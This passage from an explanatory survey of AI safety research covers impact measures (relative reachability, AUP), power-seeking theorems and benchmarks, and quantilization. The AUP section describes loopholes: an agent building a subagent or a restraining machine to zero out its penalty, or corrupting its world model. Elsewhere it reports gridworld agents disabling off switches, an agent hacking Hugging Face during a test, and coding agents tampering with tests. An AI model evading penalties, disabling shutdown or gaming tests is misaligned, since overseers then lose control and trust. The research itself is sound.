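They tested these choices with simple learning agents and averaged the results over 20 runs of 10,000 episodes each. A score of 1 means the best possible behavior, and 0 means the behavior the environment was built to expose. A third environment contains the box from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent can push the box irreversibly into a corner or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side. The table gives the results for relative reachability with discounting.

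| Environment | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on the belt | 0.8 | 0 (interferes) | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase on the belt | 0.98 | Good | 0 (offsets) | Good |
| Box | 0 (corner) | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

Only the box environment shows the penalty preventing a side effect. In the sushi and vase environments, an agent with no penalty already did well, so those two test whether the penalty makes it behave worse. Plain unreachability scored 0 on the box with every baseline, as expected of a measure that is insensitive to the size of a change.

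A fourth environment had an off switch that the agent could disable. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability penalized only lost options. It did not disable the switch when the measure also penalized gained options, but Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can keep an agent from improving anything.

The way they set β weakens the evidence. For each penalty in each environment, they tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best performance score, the hidden measure of what the designers really want. A designer who had such a score for the real world would hardly need an impact measure. The experiments show that a good value of β exists in these small worlds, but not how to find it without already knowing which behavior is safe.

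### Future tasks and the open door

Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues gave a reason for measuring impact this way in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). They argued that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that has broken the vase, for example, can't put flowers in it. So they gave the agent an extra reward for remaining able to carry out a future task, drawn at random from all the states somebody might want to reach.

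If the agent in state s needs N(s) steps to complete a future task, that task is worth γ^N(s). By itself this reward leads to interference, since saving the sushi from the customer keeps open future tasks that involve sushi. The remedy is an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy, for example doing nothing, and has ended up in state s′. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the reward comes only when both have finished:

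value of the task = E[γ^max(N(s), N(s′))].

If the real agent needs three steps and the reference agent needs five, the task counts as five steps away, so the real agent gains nothing by being faster than the reference agent. If the reference agent can't complete the task because the customer has eaten the sushi, the task is worth nothing to either agent.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without chance, an agent that receives only this extra reward can't do better than follow the baseline policy, so it has no incentive to interfere. In such a world the incentives are also the same as under relative reachability, so the paper mainly supplied a justification and a proof for something close to the existing penalty. The proof doesn't cover worlds with chance. Suppose a person who enters a room knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should let this happen in the runs where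 it was going to happen anyway, and keep the vase whole in the others. To do that, it would have to know what would have happened in each particular run, and it is unclear how it could know this outside a simulator.

The 2020 paper also reversed the advice on baselines. In its example, an agent must open the door to leave for the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty counts the predicted breakage against the agent when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Measuring from the start of the episode gives the agent a reason to close the door.

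That brings back offsetting, which the stepwise baseline had eliminated. Krakovna and colleagues reply that some offsetting is good, including closing the door. They would rule out the bad kind through the task reward, by rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is off the belt instead of only for removing it. This is reasonable, since designers have to describe the task anyway, but it means a carelessly written task reward can again cause the harm that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

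The exact version of the method avoided all interference and side effects in every experiment it could run, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A version that estimated the values with a small neural network could run on that puzzle. It caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. With two boxes, the figures were 0.53 and 2.

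The tuning was more realistic this time because it didn't require knowing the true score. For the exact agents, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest β that still allowed the agent to earn the full task reward. This resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's procedure of starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. The tuning produced a safe setting in these puzzles, but going past the safe range in a puzzle can't cause a catastrophe.

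### Doubts about the real world

In 2019 Turner asked people who were pessimistic about impact measures to explain why. Krakovna replied that her greatest concern was that effects nobody cares about would dominate the measure. Running any computer, for example, gives off heat, shifts air currents and moves countless molecules. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats an extreme example from Armstrong, in which an AI disturbs the Earth so slightly that the planets' orbits change noticeably only after a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

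It may help that an agent can't see molecules, because it then treats rooms that differ only in their molecules as the same, but such an agent might also miss poisonous gas. Krakovna thought it more promising to base the measure on a broad sample of things people care about. An agent might learn some of these from how people have already arranged their surroundings. She accepted that the measure would then depend on human values, as long as building it remained easier than teaching an AI those values in full.

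Other participants doubted that it would be easier. If people have to tell the agent which changes matter, they might as well teach it what they value and do without the penalty. Naiff and Goel later gave the best answer to this objection. People agree more about what is impactful than about what is good. Gandhi and Hitler, for example, would both have said that invading Poland was a large change. Overestimating impact is also less dangerous than underestimating it, since it only makes the agent too cautious. Where people disagree, the agent could use the highest estimate that anyone gives. This seems right for catastrophes, but in everyday matters nearly every action is a large change for somebody, so an agent that used the highest estimate would do very little.

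Chaos raises a different problem. If you take another route to work, different people may eventually be born, and the world will never again be in the state it would otherwise have reached. The same is true if you stay at home, so inaction is as irreversible as any action. Krakovna replied that options can survive even though exact states can't. Breaking a vase makes it harder to satisfy a goal that requires one, whatever the weather and whoever is alive. This reply supports the idea behind relative reachability, but the formula she and her colleagues first wrote still has the problem because it sums over exact states.

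People deal with the chaotic effects of their actions by counting only the consequences they could have foreseen, and Armstrong and Levinstein proposed the same approach for AI. Krakovna pointed out that this might give an agent a reason to cause unpredictable effects on purpose. Designers could limit how well the agent predicts the results of its actions, but that would also make it worse at its job.

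Rohin Shah had stated the problem of usefulness most generally. He thought it was hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful things. Proposals aimed at independence and safety, and usually did little to address usefulness. Turner thought that attainable utility preservation avoided several of these objections because it measures changes in the agent's abilities, not the state of the world. Krakovna suggested testing impact measures on something larger than a gridworld, such as Atari games.

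Naiff and Goel add two problems that matter more as agents become more capable. Relative reachability measures what the agent itself can still do, and a sufficiently powerful agent could change a great deal while keeping its own options open. The agent also calculates its impact with its own model of the world, so it could lower the penalty by corrupting the model so that it underestimates the impact. In 2023 they knew of almost no research on this problem for impact measures.

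Some of the people closest to the work expected little from it. Oliver Habryka, who helped to fund Turner's research in 2019, thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to lead to much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. In a 2022 comment, a researcher who had worked on impact measures, apparently Krakovna, agreed with Turner that they were "not super useful for alignment" apart from clearing up confusion, and had stopped working on them. If it was Krakovna, the main developer of relative reachability had left the topic, which is much better evidence that it was abandoned than an entry in a list of dead ideas. In the same comment, the researcher defended research on why agents seek power, which had grown out of Turner's work.

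### From a penalty to a written norm

Naiff and Goel still considered low impact a promising path, at least in the medium term, and suggested combining it with human feedback. People would rate how much an AI's actions had changed things, and developers would train the model, or a separate classifier, on the ratings. They saw ChatGPT as already a rough example, since declining a request resembles doing nothing. This is a very loose use of the idea, because training a chatbot to decline certain requests involves no baseline and no separate term for impact.

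A closer parallel appears in the documents AI companies write to describe how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a section on controlling and communicating side effects, which says the model should minimize them, "especially irreversible ones", and keep each action in proportion to the task. The examples are mostly digital: spending money, sending emails, deleting files, giving a program wider access to data. The model should prefer methods it can easily reverse. Before an irreversible step, it may need to back up files or do a trial run in case the plan fails or somebody stops it halfway.

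In one example, a user asks for help clearing out an inbox by deleting old promotional emails and unsubscribing from unread newsletters. The model should propose archiving the emails instead, so the user can recover them, and show the list of newsletters before it unsubscribes from any.

This resembles impact regularization but answers the same design questions differently. The standard of comparison is what the user agreed to. A separate section requires a shared understanding of which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, including time and money spent, and when it must stop and ask. An unread newsletter would keep arriving if the model did nothing, but stopping it isn't a side effect because the user asked for that. OpenAI also uses ordinary judgment instead of a deviation measure. According to the same section, even generating text may use up the user's time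 and money, but nobody expects a model to stop generating text for that reason.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version gives clearer guidance on authorization and on trade-offs between goals. It also changes the control of side effects from a root-level principle, which neither developers nor users could set aside in 2025, to a user-level one. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz regretted the change, but reported an AI model's opinion that it made no practical difference, given what users could already authorize. Users could indeed already widen the agreed scope, but a safeguard they can switch off offers less protection to everyone else affected by the agent's actions. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a penalty that would hold even if the person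 who set the task had asked for something dangerous.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models treats side effects as part of a general weighing of harms. It lists factors such as the probability of harm, its severity (including "how reversible or irreversible it is"), and the counterfactual impact of what Claude does. Counterfactual impact is the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened anyway, which is small when, for instance, a user could easily have found the same information elsewhere. This is close to an inaction baseline, but the constitution doesn't quantify it and weighs it alongside other factors. It also applies to harm, whereas an impact measure was meant to work without knowing which changes were harmful.

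These norms avoid several difficulties that held up the formal work. A language model has learned from human writing which changes people tend to care about, so it can ignore the positions of air molecules and tell a rescued vase from a broken one. It can also ask about doubtful cases, which an agent with an impact penalty has to settle by calculation. Developers can state the norms without simulating what would have happened if the model had done nothing.

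Written norms lack any mechanism that makes the agent comply. A penalty is part of what the agent maximizes, so a correct formula would constrain a more capable agent at least as much as a weak one. A written norm affects behavior only as far as training has instilled it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect its guidelines. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the revision came after OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. Breaking into another company's systems goes well beyond any reasonable scope, however the norm is worded.

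Such cases are also easier to detect than impact in the older sense. A tester can give an agent a task, specify what it may touch and count how often it touches anything else. The count requires no baseline and no sum over possible states, but it misses damage inside the permitted area, such as when a coding agent deletes the only copy of a file in a folder it was allowed to edit. The tests also have to be realistic, because an agent that recognizes a test might behave better in it than elsewhere. OpenAI tries to address this with a written instruction that the model should treat side effects as real even if it suspects a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. According to Mowshowitz, that instruction is still at root level in the 2026 version.

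The aim of impact regularization has thus become part of what leading developers ask of their models. There is much less evidence that they adopted its method. The norms contain no penalty formula, and avoiding needless or irreversible damage is an old enough idea that OpenAI could have reached it without reading about relative reachability. OpenAI compares its rules on scope to the principle of least privilege, a long-standing practice in computer security of giving each program only the access it needs. The proof about interference does not apply to these models either, because it assumes an agent that exactly maximizes a known reward in a world without chance.

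## Attainable utility preservation: penalizing changes in what an agent could achieve

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, thought an event has an impact on someone if it changes how well they can get what they want. Earlier impact measures compared states of the world, which he thought was the wrong thing to look at. A bomb that explodes in an empty desert can move as much matter as one that explodes in a city, but hardly anybody minds the one in the desert. Some impacts depend on having an unusual goal. If a planet's inhabitants cared only about hoarding pebbles, turning the pebbles into obsidian would be a disaster for them and for almost nobody else. Destroying the planet, however, would be bad for nearly any goal its inhabitants might have.

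Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is based on the hope that designers don't need to know what people value in order to detect events that affect nearly every goal. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner described starting with a partial goal, such as crossing a room, and penalizing the agent for changing what else it could achieve.

The penalty concerns the agent's abilities, but the argument about bombs was about people's abilities. Turner and colleagues connected the two by considering how people correct a reward. People specify a reward, watch what the agent does and revise it, which only helps if the agent can still do well by the revised reward. Nobody knows in advance what the revised reward will be, but an action that reduces the agent's ability to pursue one goal tends to reduce its ability to pursue others. Spilled paint, for instance, interferes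 with every goal that requires a clean factory floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals has therefore probably preserved its ability to pursue the right one.

### The formula

The designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not include the correct one. For each of them the agent learns Q-values, which here measure how well it could pursue that goal after a given action. Its reward for taking action a in state s is

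R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

R is the task reward, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and the sum runs over the auxiliary goals. SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing, so multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten does not change the penalty. The weight λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the robot that has to carry a box past a vase has two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in the vase and returning to its charging dock. If it does nothing, its Q-values are 0.60 for the flowers and 0.40 for the dock, so SCALE is 1. The table uses a λ of 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' first experiments.

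| Action | Flowers | Dock | PENALTY | Deducted from reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Take an ordinary step | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Break the vase | 0 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Take a master key | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Without a penalty, the route through the vase was worth 0.81 and the detour 0.66. With these deductions, discounted like any other reward, the route through the vase is worth about 0.42 and the detour about 0.60, so the robot takes the detour.

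The last row shows how AUP differs from a penalty on damage. Taking the key destroys nothing and makes the robot better at both auxiliary goals, yet the penalty is about the same as for breaking the vase. Turner and colleagues penalized gains as well as losses because people must remain able to correct the agent. A shut-down agent can't achieve anything, so avoiding shutdown raises nearly all its auxiliary Q-values, an increase that a penalty on losses alone wouldn't cover.

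### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested the formula in five small grids, each with one possible side effect. The agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, bump into a pacing person, disable an off switch, rescue a vase and then put it back on the conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. It earned 1 point for completing its task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 points if it caused the side effect. In the off-switch grid, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so the best choice was to leave the task unfinished.

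The agents used 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. They learned the auxiliary Q-values over 6,000 episodes, exploring at random for the first 4,000. Most of them then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. Turner and colleagues changed parts of the design one at a time to find out which mattered.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
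|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, penalizing only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

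Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and penalized gains. The table therefore supports those two choices more strongly than it supports measuring attainable utility instead of reachable states.

The agent without a model fails the off-switch test because it compares acting with only one step of doing nothing. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns a reward of 1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.996, as in the experiments. Staying on forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. But an agent that waits for one step can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting barely reduces the value it can attain. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore 1, when it should be about 250. The planning agent avoids this mistake by comparing what happens after several steps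 of inaction.

Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty for finishing was equal to SCALE, so the net reward was 1 − λ. Agents with a λ above 1 never finished, whichever random goals were drawn. Designers could therefore start from a setting known to be cautious and lower λ until the agent became useful.

In the crate grid, about five random auxiliary goals were enough to discourage the side effect. If the agent's abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, it would probably need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to do this. The result supports the idea that these abilities are correlated, at least in a grid with a few dozen states.

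### SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. An agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells, and a small disturbance may spread a long way. Wainwright and Eckersley thought AUP needed further research before anyone could apply it to such large and changing environments.

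Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli did this a year later in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Their agents earned reward for building gray patterns or removing red cells, and the reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked if the agent had never been there.

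SafeLife has billions of states, too many to assign a random reward to each one. "Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" used a single auxiliary reward instead. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a small neural network learned to compress the images it saw into a single number, which served as the reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximize that reward, then 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty, while the penalty's weight, λ, rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm but had no penalty.

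| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

An agent penalized for any difference from the starting state often did as well as AUP or better on side effects in the three tasks without random new cells. When cells appeared at random, the first agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. AUP still worked there because it only lightly penalized changes the agent could easily reverse, such as moving a crate.

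The single auxiliary goal was only partly random, since the network had learned to summarize what the agent saw. Turner and colleagues also tried a random weighting of the image, which cut side effects by 48% in the task with random new cells but achieved little in the others. More auxiliary goals had helped in the gridworlds and should have helped here, but agents with four or eight did worse than agents with one, and the researchers didn't know why. They suspected that the penalty might also have helped the agent learn its task, which would explain the higher rewards but is unrelated to preserving abilities.

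The main experiments tested agents in the same environments they had trained in. When agents faced a new environment in every episode, side effects tended to increase, though even the worst AUP setting produced fewer than the agent without a penalty. The SafeLife experiments showed that AUP could work in a world too large for exact calculation, but they did not establish how much of the success came from the mechanism Turner had proposed.

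### Ways around the penalty

AUP depends on a definition of doing nothing, and Turner and colleagues noted that some environments have no action that does nothing. An agent may also affect distant parts of the world without changing its own auxiliary Q-values. More seriously, a capable agent could become powerful while keeping those Q-values steady.

Turner described one such loophole in 2020. If the auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, an agent could build a machine that watches the agent and restrains it whenever it starts pursuing that goal. The agent could then gain a great deal of power for its real task while its measured ability to stay on remained the same.

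His remedy was to drop the separate auxiliary goals and penalize the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own task. An agent wants power because power helps with the task, so it can't gain useful power without raising this measure. The revised penalty ignored immediate reward and counted only gains:

λ · max(E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅)).

V is the most reward the agent could collect from a state by pursuing its task, s′ is the state after acting, and s″ is the state after doing nothing. The denominator is the reward the agent would lose by waiting instead of acting optimally. In the off-switch grid, the agent left the switch alone under this version whenever λ was above 0.125, while the original version without a model required a λ above 1.

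Stuart Armstrong found a way around this version too. The agent builds a second, powerful agent, called a subagent, to pursue the task and to interfere with the original agent so that its prospects stay the same whatever it does. Acting is then no better or worse for the original agent than doing nothing, so its penalty disappears. The penalty doesn't apply to the subagent. In an appendix on how a subagent could become powerful, Armstrong remarks that it would have many ways to hold the original agent's expected rewards constant.

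Building the subagent might still incur a penalty, but Armstrong showed how careful timing could avoid this. If the agent finishes on schedule, the subagent spends its first turn restraining the agent and then starts on the task. If the agent pauses for a turn, the subagent starts on the task as soon as it exists. The task begins at the same time either way, so at each step building is worth no more than doing nothing.

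Relative reachability has a similar weakness. Turner basically agreed with Armstrong that an agent able to restrict its own future actions could undermine AUP. He did not have a solution, but he hoped a better design would remove the incentive to do this, just as design changes had dealt with earlier objections.

The Q-values are also hard to obtain outside a simulator. In SafeLife, learning them for one goal took a million steps. For an agent that edits software or answers email, it isn't obvious what the auxiliary goals would be or how the agent could practice them.

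In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) kept AUP's penalty but replaced the Q-values with scores from several overseers, which can be weaker language models. Each overseer scores both the action being considered and a safe default, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the two scores. Overman and Bayati also adjust λ automatically by adding η(ℓ − α) after each action, where ℓ is the harm done, α is the rate of harm the user will accept and η is the size of the adjustment. With an α of 0.05 and an η of 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful action.

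The average harm eventually falls to α or below, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof of this assumes that the default action is harmless, that every other action gets some penalty, and that somebody observes the harm after each action. In a test with a coding agent that had secret instructions to insert security flaws, the rate of flawed code stayed close to the chosen target. At a target of 5%, the agent solved about half as many problems as it did without oversight.

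Overman and Bayati's method descends directly from AUP, which they credit and whose sum of absolute differences they use. But their penalty is based on an overseer's opinion of a piece of code rather than on what the agent could achieve, so it keeps the form of AUP's penalty without Turner's account of impact. They also note that their method controls how often harm occurs over the long run and is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, which were a main reason for wanting an impact measure.

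### The power-seeking theorems

If the penalty works by discouraging agents from gaining power, it matters whether they would otherwise seek it. Turner conjectured that the best strategies for badly specified goals tend to be catastrophic because they involve gaining power. Many researchers had argued informally that power is useful for almost any goal, and critics had replied that this argument attributed human instincts to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove part of the claim. The finished paper was published at NeurIPS in 2021.

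They define power as the average ability to achieve goals drawn from some range:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

V_R(s, γ) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect from state s if its goal were R, and E averages over possible goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can move to any of three states, including its current one, and stay there has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

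The main theorems rest on a symmetry. Suppose that going left leads to one place, A, where the agent must stay, while going right lets it choose between B and C and stay there. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these places. Going left is best in the two where A gets the 3, and going right is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, the action with more options is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. Some further conditions apply, for instance about which states the agent can reach by other routes.

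Shutdown typically leaves an agent in one state for good, while an agent that stays on could end up in many different states. If there are 999 of these, and a single state has the highest reward, shutdown is optimal in only one out of every 1,000 ways of rearranging the rewards among the states. This part of the theory assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so the rewards it gets along the way don't matter.

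The theorems cover agents that behave optimally in a fully observable world with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, and said they did not yet understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone. Counting rearrangements also treats every assignment of rewards as equally relevant, although designers don't choose rewards at random. The result therefore describes what to expect of an arbitrary goal, and leaves open how far it applies to one that people have chosen with care.

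In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the argument to agents that are not optimal. The extended argument depends on whether changing some parameter, such as the agent's goal, can redirect it toward different outcomes. Their result covers satisficers, as Turner formalized them, and even quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over plans. It also covers some agents trained by reinforcement learning, under certain assumptions about training.

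In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) examined both of Turner's results along with theorems by other researchers, and raised five challenges to using the leading theorems as evidence that AI threatens humanity. By October 2024, Turner himself thought the first paper had wrongly treated reward as the agent's goal, when reward is a signal that shapes what a network learns during training. He admitted that he sometimes fantasized about retracting it, so that people would stop using optimal policies to forecast what trained systems will do. He thought the sequel was more relevant to real training, but not free of the same mistake.

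### Power aversion and its benchmarks

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), combined AUP with the power-seeking theory. The 2023 graveyard identifies "power aversion" as the successor to impact measures, but the *Appendices to the live agendas* list no researchers or papers for it. The main document, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, lists Turner under activation engineering, which steers a network's output by changing its internal signals.

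The same document lists *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023) among evaluations of existing models. That paper introduced MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with human annotations of ethical violations. *SysAdmin*, a benchmark by Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), follows that paper in defining power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires.

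Azarm and colleagues put seven leading language models in charge of a simulated Linux computer. In one task, the model has to create a user account that can only read log files. The researchers count it as power-seeking if the model also gives itself unrestricted access to the machine. They compare the access it takes with the least access the task requires, which avoids the difficulty of defining inaction. In some conditions the researchers added pressure, such as a warning that they would terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests.

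Across 2,800 tasks, the estimated rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. These figures were corrected using human judgments, because the language models that graded the transcripts tended to count any excessive action as power-seeking. When prompts explicitly asked for power-seeking, the graders detected it every time. Azarm and colleagues found that gaming the tests and resisting changes to their goals were more pronounced problems in the models than power-seeking.

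Turner's theorems have been cited for the view that sufficiently capable systems will seek power to accomplish "any goal". The theorems are weaker than that, because they apply to most rearrangements of a reward function, not all, and only under certain symmetries. Low rates of power-seeking in language models don't refute the theorems, because these models are not optimal maximizers of a known reward.

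Other papers use the term "power-seeking" differently. In *PropensityBench* (2025), it is one of the kinds of pressure that testers apply to a model, which has nearly all its processing capacity at the lowest level and less than 1% at the highest. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on giving models long-term memory, includes a routine check in which another model rates answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they express a desire for power or influence. This measures what a model writes about power, which may differ from what it does with access to a server. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests whether language-model agents pursue instrumental behaviors and cites the 2021 theorems.

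Researchers now regularly use benchmarks to measure power-seeking, but these benchmarks use neither the POWER formula nor AUP's penalty. The concern behind them is older than Turner's work, though some of the benchmark papers cite the theorems as a reason for it. In one experiment that combined the two lines of work, Overman and Bayati applied their version of the AUP penalty to MACHIAVELLI games and reduced ethical violations, in one setting with almost no loss of reward.

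### Turner's predictions and second thoughts

When Turner finished a long series of essays on impact in early 2020, he published his probabilities for his main claims. He gave 65% to the claim that some version of AUP solves side effects for agents less capable than humans, across an extremely wide range of real tasks. For superhuman agents, he gave 70% to his conjecture about catastrophe and power, and 85% to AUP preventing catastrophe if the conjecture was true. The last two figures imply a probability of about 60% that the conjecture is true and AUP would prevent catastrophe.

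The 85% concerned an ideal agent that is penalized for gaining power, however one might eventually measure that, and not any formula he had written. He gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula exists that would solve the problem, which was consistent with the loopholes he and Armstrong had been discussing.

Two years later, in an account of his mistakes during his doctorate, Turner called AUP pointless for aligning artificial general intelligence. He was still pleased that preserving one arbitrary goal could make an agent cautious in a complicated environment. But he thought he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. He had preferred comfortable problems with clear boundaries, where he could keep proving theorems whether or not they were useful.

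This is strong evidence that AUP's inventor had given up on it as a solution for advanced AI, but weaker evidence that it could not have worked. Turner had become enthusiastic about a different theory, of how values form in people and might form in AI, and noticed that he now felt worse about the older approaches. He reported no failed experiment, and the new theory implied no specific objection to those approaches. He suspected that he had never had much hope for them and could only now admit it. His 65% claim about weaker agents has still not been tested on anything close to the range of tasks he had in mind.

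In October 2024 he gave a reason based on how AI had developed. Between 2018 and 2021 he had expected a longer path to advanced AI, with robots and agents that learned by reinforcement in simulated worlds, but developers instead built systems that learned language and general concepts from human writing. He found it hard to imagine that a robot based on such a system would know its owner wanted a clean room and still smash the vases to finish sooner. It seemed more likely to him that the robot would break one by accident because it failed to predict the effect of its movement.

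AUP would not prevent that accident, since the agent calculates the penalty from the same predictions. But an agent can understand a request and still not respect its purpose, as coding agents that tamper with their tests have shown. Turner still thought AUP might one day help language-model agents recognize when to check with a person before doing something drastic, though he added that asking them to check might be enough.

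## Quantilization: limiting how hard an agent optimizes

An impact measure needs an account of which changes matter, whereas Jessica Taylor's quantilizer relies on ordinary behavior being fairly safe. It starts with a trusted distribution, called the base distribution, that gives each action a probability. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top tenth.

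MIRI gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose utility function ignores market crashes. Suppose a professional trader would choose among five plans with the probabilities in the second column.

| Plan | Trader | Expected profit | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash the market and profit from it | 0.001 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Excellent honest strategy | 0.049 | 12 | 0.49 |
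| Good strategy | 0.15 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary strategy | 0.60 | 5 | 0 |
| Poor strategy | 0.20 | −2 | 0 |

A maximizer crashes the market. The 0.1-quantilizer starts with the best plan and works down the ranking until it has collected 0.1 of the trader's probability. The two best plans supply 0.05, and the third supplies the other 0.05. Dividing these probabilities by 0.1 makes them add up to 1. When q is 1, the agent imitates the trader. As q shrinks, the agent becomes more like a maximizer that considers only what the trader might do, and at a q of 0.001 it crashes the market every time.

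### The bound and why it is the best available

Write D(a) for the base probability of action a and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. The quantilizer drops an action, raises it to D(a)/q or, at the threshold, keeps part of it. So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the cost of an action, meaning any harm that the utility function leaves out, and assume it is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) · c(a) / q = E_D[c] / q.

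The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If a disaster has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of disaster. If the base distribution causes a disaster with probability 0.001, a 0.1-quantilizer causes one with probability at most 0.01. The agent in the table reaches this limit because the crash is the highest-scoring plan. If harmful plans scored badly, the quantilizer would drop them and be safer than the trader.

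The designers only have to believe that the expected cost of the base distribution D is low, at most some k, and don't have to know what the cost is. No other strategy then offers more expected utility than a quantilizer for the same guarantee. In the worst case for a strategy S, all the cost falls on the action with the highest ratio S(a)/D(a), and the expected cost of S is k times that ratio. To guarantee an expected cost of at most k/q, the designers must therefore keep every ratio at or below 1/q. They get the most expected utility within that limit by raising the probability of the best action as far as allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. An action that D never takes could have an unlimited cost, so the quantilizer never takes it either.

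### Satisficers, trust and repetition

The idea of settling for less than the maximum is older than quantilization. A satisficer accepts any plan that scores above some threshold, including crashing the market, and its rule does not favor ordinary plans. It could also build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to reach almost any score. A quantilizer will seldom do so if building one is rare in the base distribution. MIRI presents quantilization as a formalization of satisficing, but quantilization's safety comes from the base distribution, which a plain satisficer lacks.

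*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems with agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked it. The survey also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. A uniform distribution over all plans is unsuitable, because most of those plans are unlike anything a person would choose. Turner and Tadepalli's power-seeking result covers quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution, and therefore doesn't count against those that start from human behavior.

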